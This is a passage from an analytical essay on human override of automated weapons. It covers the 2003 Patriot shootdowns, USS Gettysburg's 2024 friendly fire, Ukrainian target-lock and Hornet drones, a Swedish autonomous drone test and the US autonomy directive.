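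In the earlier missile example, a late picture left 3 seconds for the operator's reaction and the link's delay, too little even for a quick operator. An earlier picture left 8 seconds, which would be enough for some operators but not others. Elbit says an operator can stop a SkyStriker until two seconds before impact, so the error would have to be visible 7 to 12 seconds before impact. If the SkyStriker dived at 100 metres per second, it would then be 700 metres to 1.2 kilometres from the target, and the operator would have to recognise a civilian at that distance.

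## Patriot in 2003: a veto that failed

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. British investigators concluded that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. That is several times the 5 to 10 seconds that one alert person might need to stop an attack. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18, over Iraq. Both times, the operators' screens showed an incoming enemy missile that did not exist.

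### From radar track to interceptor

Two people in a van run a Patriot battery's engagements, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track". According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a computer classifies the object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. This is an electronic challenge to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators see the computer's classification as an icon, so they have a symbol to check but no picture of the object.

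What happens next depends on the mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of contact with the system, much of it as a US Army psychologist. The two modes he describes differ at one step:

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the track | The computer, with people adding outside information | The same |
| Starting the attack | Only if the operator authorises it | Unless the operator halts it |
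| After launch | The operator can abort the missile in flight | The same |

Operators must therefore approve an engagement in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it proceeds unless they stop it. In both modes the interceptor guides itself after launch. The PAC-3, the newer of the two types used in Iraq, destroys its target by colliding with it and deploys its seeker only as it gets close. It locks on after launch and is not guaranteed to lock on to the object that the symbol on the operators' display represents.

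Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted almost any risk of a mistaken shot. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, so when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came away impressed, and he thinks its confidence turned into unjustified trust.

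### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had begun its descent. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radar missile heading straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

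The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working largely alone. The term does not refer to automatic firing. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no wider picture of the air traffic around it.

The inquiry doesn't state the firing mode, but it says the crew "launched the missile" after the track had met every criterion, which describes a human decision. Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode by then. Both accounts can be true, because he describes the batteries of 2 April as automatic for ballistic missiles, whereas the Tornado appeared as an anti-radar missile. Most likely, then, the crew approved this shot, and the first of the two failures wasn't a failed veto.

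Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The inquiry gives one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on the system's human factors, gives less than 10 seconds. Neither explains when the count starts. FlightGlobal puts the range at 25 kilometres, which an anti-radar missile flying at 1,200 km/h would cover in 75 seconds. The minute may therefore be roughly the time until a real missile would have struck, and the 10 seconds the part of it in which the crew had to decide. The crew could have questioned the neighbouring battery in a minute, but could barely have queried the symbol in less than 10 seconds.

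Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. The computer's programmers had also made its criteria broad enough to cover anti-radar missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them.

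Nobody outside the van could have stepped in. The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence, and the Tornado's crew had followed the published return procedure without knowing that their transponder was not working. The Patriot crew could have switched off its radar, as crews do against a Harpy, but that would have left the troops it was protecting without cover. An anti-radar missile did hit a Patriot battery during the war, but it came from a US Air Force F-16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot disabled the battery before it could shoot.

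### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In principle, a person now had to approve a launch instead of vetoing it, but "ready" doesn't sound like a command to fire.

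On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier and had reached the area of Karbala. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was in charge of the batteries' engagements, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch. His order supplied the last of three conditions:

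| Condition for a launch | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| The computer classes a track as a ballistic missile | Met, by a false track | Met |
| The battery is in automatic mode | Met | Met |
| A launcher is at ready | Not met | Met |

The first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and the safeguard worked only if the director remembered how a switch was set in another vehicle.

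Hawley led the Army's study of the human factors behind the two incidents, and his team read documents from the official inquiries. But he published this version 14 years later, and the Army's board reports are classified, so the detail about standby and ready rests largely on his word. A press report in the AI Incident Database supports part of his account. According to a Central Command summary it cites, the battery reported an incoming missile to headquarters, which wrongly designated the track as a missile. In the database's own entry, *Incident 445*, an operator instead fired two missiles at the jet. Hawley's version deserves more weight because that entry also misidentifies Patriot, an Army system, as a Navy one.

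The sources also disagree about what the track was, and this conflict is harder to resolve. According to the Central Command summary, the battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley's 2007 report also calls the jet misclassified. In his 2017 account, however, the symbol didn't correspond to any real object, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. If Hawley's later account is right, the operators couldn't have learned anything about White's aircraft from the symbol, because it didn't represent that aircraft, but they could still have noticed that the supposed missile wasn't behaving like one.

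The Army's board of inquiry believed that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand because he hadn't. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. No published source gives the number of seconds he had, but he needed some of them to realise that a missile was in the air, because he had only given an order to prepare. The usual time test leaves out this step. He had the authority to stop the missile and, as far as anyone has reported, a working abort, but an override of this kind fails when the person holding it doesn't know that the attack has begun.

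### The case for automatic fire

Armies want an automatic mode because missiles may arrive in salvos. If a battery must engage twenty ballistic missiles within a minute, an operator who needs 5 to 10 seconds to approve each launch can approve only 6 to 12, and the remaining missiles get through. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a near-autonomous mode is necessary against such an attack, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also do harm by holding it back. He adds that even a single ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to handle the engagement themselves. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 6 to 7 minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and 3 to 4 minutes for its Al Samoud. Defenders have only part of that time, because the radar has to find the missile and the interceptor has to reach it.

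The slides also compare the costs. Failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If *p* is the chance that the track is a real missile, *M* the deaths from a missile that gets through and *F* the deaths from a mistaken shot, then firing saves lives on average when:

*p > F ÷ (M + F)*

With *M* at 1,000 and *F* at 10, a crew should fire if it thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the missile is real. This is a strong argument for firing early at ballistic missiles aimed at cities or troop camps, but it doesn't apply to the Tornado, which was mistaken for an anti-radar missile, a threat to the battery itself. If such a missile would have killed five soldiers and the mistaken shot killed two airmen, the threshold rises to 29 per cent. (Losing the battery could also have exposed other troops to later missiles,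 which would lower the threshold again.) Crews had learned to engage both kinds of threat early, although the stakes were very different.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for it, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at targets that Patriot was defending. Permission from a distant headquarters is the slowest form of approval, though, so this case doesn't show that a crew in the van couldn't have approved each shot.

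The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths. The board was much less satisfied with how the system had operated. It said the largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

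At that ratio even very rare errors matter. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But American batteries made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. Had Iraq fired 400 missiles and the batteries made the same two mistakes, the share would have been half of one per cent, and the case for automatic fire would have been much stronger. The commander's choice of mode should therefore depend on the traffic overhead, much as an RAF crew's choice of Brimstone mode depended on the number of civilian vehicles on the ground. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles did not protect White, because his aircraft was misclassified as one.

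### Crews trained to trust the machine

Critics reply that the people in the van were supervisors in name only. American air-defence systems must operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined that requirement. In his experience, officials accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

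Most of the evidence for this comes from the Army. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley's 2007 report, this knowledge never reached operator training or tactical procedures, and crews went on believing that the system wouldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army placed inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its board of inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. A crew that has never met a false alarm in training has little reason to suspect one in combat, and automation bias makes the crew even more likely to trust the system.

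Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a paper he drafted in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns.

Hawley makes two arguments that lead to different remedies. If the crews failed because the Army had trained them badly, better training could make their veto effective. But he also argues that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and that expecting them to do it reliably may be unreasonable, in which case training would help only so far. The Tornado fits the first argument, since a crew used to false alarms might have waited. The F/A-18 case suggests a third remedy, which is to use separate commands for preparing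 to fire and firing.

The official recommendations mostly favoured giving operators more to do. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that urged crews to operate the system manually instead of leaving it on automatic. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair its IFF equipment, and was puzzled that nobody had done so after years of poor results in exercises.

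After the 2003 incidents, the Army added oversight to the decision to fire, included similar incidents in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that the Army hadn't substantially lengthened its training.

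### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles.

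The Navy's investigation treats the shooting as the captain's decision, so the failure was in a human's approval, as it probably was with the Tornado. The causes were also similar. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment wasn't working and that the people on watch didn't know. A data network that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing over and that a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown". The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the carrier's group.

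The investigation called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him. That judgement is easier to defend than the reprimand recommended in the F/A-18 case of 2003, because this captain knew he was firing. But he was relying on the same faulty picture as everyone around him, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in the Aegis combat system, including an IFF fault that also affected other ships.

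Other people did notice the mistake and warn of it but, as in Kabul, they couldn't stop the weapon themselves. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's lawyer saw friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. The Navy recorded both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 pm, so an order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent the second.

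The second missile missed, but probably not because anyone aborted it. The jet's crew saw it turn towards them, and the pilot lit the afterburners to outrun it. He had his hand on the ejection handle when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. On this account, it may have run short of energy. The War Zone's summary of the investigation mentions calls to cease fire that people on the ship ignored or didn't hear, but no abort.

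### More batteries, heavier attacks

Supervised air defences have become common. In Iraq in 2003, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allies deployed another 22. Attacks have grown since then. In 2026, after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. This was much closer to the saturation attack that engineers designed automatic modes to handle than anything Patriot faced in 2003, which makes purely manual operation harder to justify.

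NDTV reports that three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what Central Command called an "apparent friendly fire incident", which Kuwait acknowledged. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command did not initially say which weapon had hit the jets, or whether a person had approved the shots or failed to stop them.

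## Drones that finish the attack themselves: Ukraine and a Swedish test

As far as anyone has reported, the Patriot crews of 2003 could still have reached their interceptors by radio. Ukrainian drone pilots often can't reach their drones in the last seconds before impact, because Russian jamming or the drone's dive has broken the link. Many of these drones now keep flying on their own towards an object the pilot has marked. In a Swedish test in January 2026, the drone also chose the object itself, while a pilot who could have stopped it stood by.

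### How target lock works

Soldiers call the Ukrainian function target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described it in an interview that the news agency UNIAN relayed. The pilot marks a target in the live video, and software on the drone then follows it in the camera image and corrects the course towards it. If jamming cuts the video or the command channel, the drone keeps flying towards the marked target.

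The pilot's role so far resembles that of a Harop operator. But IAI advertises that the Harop's operator can abort an attack, while Ukrainian makers advertise that their drones can finish one without an operator.

The technology is not rare or expensive. Bohdan Sas, president of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, said the final lock and guidance are relatively easy to automate. Developers can combine OpenCV, a free image-processing library, with a machine-learning program that recognises the target. Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a target-lock module, the TFL-1, that attaches to existing drones.

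The operator may have little to do even while the link works. Ukraine's defence ministry says that during the last phase of an attack by the LITAVR drone, the operator controls only the speed and everything else happens automatically. The ministry doesn't mention a way to cancel the attack. If there is none, an operator who sees a child beside the target could slow the drone down but couldn't steer it away or call off the attack.

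A lock can fail when the software loses the marked lorry behind a bridge and picks up a different one on the other side. An attack can still kill bystanders when the lock works, because target lock, as Zhluktenko describes it, follows the lorry without checking who is nearby. A lorry at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in 10 seconds, which may take it from an empty stretch of road to a crowded bus stop.

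### Losing the link in the dive

Pilots often lose the signal just before impact, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Jamming is one cause, but the drone's own movement can also break the link. The Hornet, an attack drone made by the American-backed company Perennial Autonomy, exchanges video and commands with its operator through a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Zhluktenko said that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes make the antenna lose the satellite.

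The length of the dive follows from the height *h* at which it begins, the speed *v* and the dive angle *θ*:

*t = h ÷ (v × sin θ)*

Euromaidan Press gives the Hornet a usual operating height of 300 to 500 metres and a dive speed of 200 to 300 km/h. At a constant speed and an assumed angle of 45 degrees, the dive lasts this long:

| Height at the start | At 200 km/h | At 300 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 7.6 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
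| 500 m | 12.7 seconds | 8.5 seconds |

An alert operator needs roughly 5 to 10 seconds to stop an attack, and a drone at these speeds needs nearly 2 more to pull out of its dive. So even with a perfect link, an operator could stop only some of these dives, and none if the antenna loses the satellite as the nose goes down.

The pilot's last real chance to stop the attack therefore comes before the dive. If the link breaks 10 seconds before impact, a pilot who needs 5 to 10 seconds to respond must see the problem 15 to 20 seconds before impact, when a Hornet is still roughly 900 metres to a kilometre from its target.

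The pilot thus loses the override when the link fails, which is the situation target lock is meant for. While the link works, target lock mostly spares the pilot some difficult steering. It turns misses into hits only after the link is lost, so nobody could have stopped those extra hits at the end.

A more reliable link would help, and some crews believe they have one. Farrell (2026) visited a regiment for *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*. The regiment flies the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone, from control rooms that can be anywhere in Ukraine. A crew member told him in September 2026 that the newer satellite-linked drones don't lose signal.

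Three weeks later, on 14 October, a Ukrainian presidential adviser said that SpaceX had limited Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to 160 km/h without warning. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning*. At those speeds, a drone would travel between 300 and 670 metres while nobody could give it a command. A 20-second interruption would last longer than any dive in the table.

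President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that above 161 km/h Starlink shuts off completely and "we lose the drone" (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine has confirmation Starlink speed restrictions apply only within its territory*). He was particularly concerned about interceptor drones, which have to chase jet-powered Russian ones. But if the limit also applies in a dive, a Hornet would exceed it and lose its connection every time it dived, even with its antenna pointing at the satellite.

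Who imposed the limit is in dispute. According to Kyiv Independent's *'Planned operation' — Zelensky confirms Ukraine's Starlink access not fully restored*, Ukraine either got no answer from American channels or was told that the problems were technical. Zelenskyy rejected that explanation because Starlink terminals had worked at higher speeds in cars that Ukraine sent to the European Union. Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy accuses SpaceX of restricting Starshield terminal speeds* reports that the terminals were working at higher speeds again by 24 October, that Zelenskyy complained of a renewed limit in November, and that SpaceX called this claim false. Whatever the cause, an operator's ability to stop a drone now depends partly on a foreign company's network.

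### Flying on or breaking off

A drone that continues its attack when the link breaks could be designed to stop instead, with much the same technology. Blaze, an interceptor drone made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, locks on to its target by itself after a person has confirmed the engagement, and destroys itself if the link fails.

A Blaze stops its attack if it loses contact with its operator, but a Hornet continues if the operator has already marked a target, whatever the last picture showed.

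The military argument for flying on is strong. If attack drones destroyed themselves whenever they lost contact, any jammer powerful enough to cut the link would protect every lorry around it. Suppose that a share *e* of the attacks that continue without a link end in a mistake, such as hitting the wrong vehicle or killing bystanders. Breaking off all of these attacks gives up this many correct ones for each mistake it prevents:

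*correct attacks lost per mistake prevented = (1 − e) ÷ e*

If 2 per cent of these attacks end in a mistake, an army that breaks them off loses 49 correct attacks for each mistake it prevents, and few commanders would accept that. If 20 per cent do, it loses 4. The percentages are invented, but the ratio depends on how often the situation at the target goes wrong after the operator's last look, not on how often the enemy jams. Frequent jamming increases the number of attacks that an army gives up by breaking off, but it doesn't by itself justify flying on over a busy town.

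An interceptor like Blaze usually works over the country it defends, where a stray explosion endangers the defender's own civilians, which may be one reason for its cautious default. An army could let crews set the default for each flight, as RAF crews could choose a mode for the later Brimstone. Drones would then fly on over an empty supply road and break off near a village. This would require very little extra equipment, but somebody would have to know whether the drone was over the road or the village.

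### The air-base attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases in an operation it called Spider's Web, using small drones that it had secretly brought nearby in lorries. It reported hits on 41 aircraft. UNIAN reports that, according to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads then activated automatically when they detected targets.

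This goes further than target lock, where the pilot marks the aircraft the drone will attack. A drone that follows a route and activates its warhead when it detects something may choose the aircraft itself, although people have chosen the base, the route and the type of target. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) cites a more cautious assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. The institute judged that AI tools had likely been critical in training the drones' software, which could recognise targets, indicate possible strike points on each and guide the drone if the connection failed.

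Even if Ukraine's account is accurate, an air base was a good place for such a fallback. A parked bomber is large, distinctively shaped and stationary, and few civilians are near it. The time since the operator last looked therefore mattered much less there than it would on a public road.

The attack is fair evidence that Ukraine had built an automatic fallback, but weak evidence of how well it worked. Ukraine hasn't said how many drones lost their signal or how many of the 41 hits came from those drones, and it has reason to advertise its technology after such a spectacular attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged at about that time that neither side was yet using AI drones in large numbers, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

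### Drones that propose targets

By the middle of 2026, Ukrainian units were sending Hornet drones to hunt for lorries and fuel tankers far behind the front. An unnamed officer of the First Corps Azov explained the method in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Each unit receives a section of road, intelligence officers decide which types of vehicle and cargo take priority, and the drones fly there "in hunting mode". The software can recognise a vehicle's type and attack it without an operator.

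The officer said that his corps doesn't use it that way. Its policy is that only an operator decides to strike, although he also said that a person "usually" makes the final decision and that the whole process could run without one "if necessary". As with the Harop, the human's role may depend on an order rather than on anything built into the machine. His answer also covers only one corps, in an operation that he said involved units from all over Ukraine.

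Other accounts agree on the normal procedure. *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet United24 Media, cites the German newspaper BILD as reporting that the software highlights, classifies and prioritizes objects in the picture, and that an operator approves a target before the drone attacks. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes the operator's job as just approving the targets that the Hornet designates. Zhluktenko said all systems now in the field still have a human in the loop to a significant degree.

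If these accounts are right, the operator of a Hornet approves the attack and can then stop it until the link breaks. Most of the protection comes from the approval, and an operator handling several drones has less time for each. The Azov officer nevertheless described being able to launch several at once as an advantage of the AI. The picture can show that a vehicle is a fuel tanker, but not whether its fuel is for an army depot or a hospital generator, so the operator also needs intelligence about the cargo.

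Russian units have painted lorries in bold white stripes and swirls, which TWZ interprets as an attempt to confuse the drones' software. The paint suggests that Russian commanders take automatic recognition seriously, but it would make just as much sense against software that only proposes targets.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, goes further than most of these sources. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The accuracy of that claim depends partly on whether target lock counts as autonomous.

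The claims about Ukraine's drones have very different support:

| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Drones fly on to a marked object after the link breaks | A serving analyst, makers and the defence ministry, in UNIAN | Strong, although nobody outside the Ukrainian side and its suppliers has confirmed it |
| Some drones attacked by themselves in June 2025 | Ukraine's own account, in UNIAN; a cautious outside assessment in Defense News | Plausible, but without numbers |
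| The Hornet proposes targets and an operator approves them | United24 Media, Euromaidan Press | Fairly strong, and consistent with the Azov officer's account |
| The Hornet can attack without approval | One unnamed officer whose corps uses it, in TWZ | Plausible |
| A Hornet has attacked without approval | Nobody in these accounts | Unproven |

No independent count of hits and misses seems to be public for any of these drones. The closest available figure is a vendor's claim about a different product. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, said that munitions assisted by its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts (Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). That rate depends on which drones the company counts. If an army launches 100 drones, 60 reach the target area and 45 hit, the hit rate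 is 75 per cent of arrivals but 45 per cent of launches.

Even an accurate hit rate would not measure human control, because a drone strike on a school bus that the operator marked by mistake would count as a hit.

### The Swedish test

The clearest public example of a drone that selects its own target with a person on standby is a weapon that BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, demonstrated on a test range. The weapon comes from ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme the company leads. BAE Systems Bofors first showed it publicly in Sweden in January 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. Scaleout Systems, a company founded by Uppsala University researchers, supplied the artificial intelligence.

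Before the drone took off, people set the mission's parameters, which made an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable target, and pressed a button to start. The drone also relied on a map drawn by a human, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. It then searched for, recognised and located possible targets, ranked the engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. A pilot could have intervened but didn't.

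Scaleout explains the ranking in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The program gives each detected object a weighted score, which takes account of such things as its type, how often the drone has seen it and how confident the recognition software is. The highest score becomes the target. Scaleout doesn't give the weights, but a simplified version with two factors shows how much depends on them:

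*score = weight of type × value of type + weight of confidence × confidence*

Suppose the software identifies an engineering vehicle, valued at 1.0, with 60 per cent confidence and a radar vehicle, valued at 0.7, with 90 per cent confidence. With weights of 0.7 for type and 0.3 for confidence, the engineering vehicle scores 0.88 and the radar vehicle 0.76. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the radar vehicle scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.76. Whoever sets the weights therefore influences the choice without seeing either vehicle. The drone still selects the individual object, because nobody knows before the flight what it will detect or with what confidence.

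Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* does not list the other objects on the range, so it is unclear how hard the drone's choice of target was in January. The task was easy if only one engineering vehicle stood there and no civilian vehicle resembled it.

### How long the pilot had

Tom's Hardware reports about 200 seconds of reconnaissance and less than 320 seconds for the whole mission. At most about 120 seconds therefore remained for the approach and the attack:

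| Stage | Time | What the pilot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | About 200 seconds | Check the detections and end the mission |
| Approach to the chosen vehicle | Less than 120 seconds | Take control or prevent the drop |
| Fall of the charge | A few seconds at most from a low height | Nothing |

The speed usually given with these figures, about 20 metres per second, is less certain. It comes from Scaleout's account of an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. Scaleout lists the target types there as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, with no engineering vehicle, so its account may well describe a different flight with similar software.

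If the ALMA drone did fly at that speed, it covered up to 2.4 kilometres in 120 seconds. A pilot who took 10 seconds to notice an error and act would have used up 200 metres of that. The pilot therefore had an ample margin and was in a far better position than a Hornet operator in a dive. Aborting is also simpler when the drone drops a charge, because it only has to keep the charge on board and doesn't have to swerve.

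The limit is the moment of release, not the moment of impact. Without air resistance, a charge falls from a height *h* in

*t = √(2h ÷ g)*

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. That is 2 seconds from 20 metres and about 3 seconds from 50. A pilot who counts down to the explosion would be late by that much.

The time a pilot has to check a target could also shrink without warning. Scaleout writes that if a more valuable target comes into view during a mission, the system can react without an operator. A pilot who has spent a minute checking one vehicle may then have to start again with another. If the drone switches targets 200 metres before the drop, the pilot has 10 seconds to check the new one. The same problem arises when the drone loses sight of its target, flies to the last known position and looks for it again. After 30 seconds, a vehicle moving at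 50 km/h has travelled more than 400 metres, and the drone may find another of the same type instead. A designer could solve much of this by requiring new approval for every change of target.

The published accounts don't make clear what the pilot saw. Scaleout's system can send detections to a ground station and show them on a tactical map, with a position and a level of confidence for each. A marker on a map, like the symbol on a Patriot operator's screen, shows only the machine's classification. Live video would give the pilot a much better way to check it.

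A map might still reveal some mistakes. The drone estimates distance from the size of an object in the picture and the known size of that type of vehicle:

*distance = focal length × real length ÷ length in the picture*

If the software takes a 5-metre van for a 7-metre military vehicle, it overestimates the distance by 40 per cent. It would place a van 500 metres away at 700 metres, and one 100 metres away at 140. As the drone flew from 500 to 100 metres away, the marker for a parked van would move about 160 metres across the map, unless the software's averaging hid the movement. A pilot trained to look for this could recognise that the classification was wrong, but one who believed the marker would conclude that the van was driving.

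### A link that was there but not needed

Reports of the test seem to disagree about the radio link. Amir says the pilot had a continuous connection to the drone. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* claims full autonomy without reliance on "continuous radio links for flight path adjustment".

All three can be true, because a drone can carry a working radio and still do its searching, ranking and steering on its onboard computer. Scaleout's technical account supports this reading, because its software sends detections live when a link is available and stores them for later when it isn't. A link to a pilot is also an obvious safety measure on a test range when the aircraft is carrying explosives.

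The pilot could have intervened in the test because nobody was jamming the range. Scaleout promotes its software for places where the enemy does jam, and there the drone would keep selecting and attacking targets with the pilot unable to stop it. Storing reports until the link returned wouldn't help, because the pilot would learn which vehicle the drone had chosen only after the attack. A drone that lost its link could instead keep searching but not detonate its charge until someone responded.

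In June, at a Swedish air force base, Scaleout tested how software handled a lost connection. Its engineers weakened and then cut the link to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer kept processing images and sent its stored results when the link returned. This was a useful test of the software's endurance, but it involved no attack that an operator could have called off.

The January demonstration didn't test the override either, because the pilot had no reason to use it. The same was true of the Fire Shadow demonstration in 2011. In January, the pilot may have been watching every detection closely or only making sure that the drone stayed on the range. Amir notes that BAE's announcement leaves out the strike, so the maker has not explained the pilot's role.

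A proper trial would include attacks that the pilot should stop. Testers could park a civilian lorry that resembles the target, or place dummies beside the right vehicle after the drone has chosen it, without telling the pilot which flights would include these changes. They would measure the time from the first visible sign of the problem to the pilot's command, and from the command to the drone's response. In some flights they would also jam the link.

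One successful abort would not be enough. If a safety function works in every one of *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is about

*3 ÷ n*

If thirty attempted aborts all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 10 per cent. If three hundred succeeded without a failure, it could be as high as 1 per cent. The public accounts of the January test include no attempted abort.

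## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Three senior officials must approve an American military drone that chooses its own target, as the Swedish one did, before it is developed, and three must approve it before troops can use it. A drone that only flies on to an object its operator has marked needs neither approval. This distinction comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012. In War on the Rocks, a former member of the Pentagon office that later rewrote the directive calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The latest published version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), although President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

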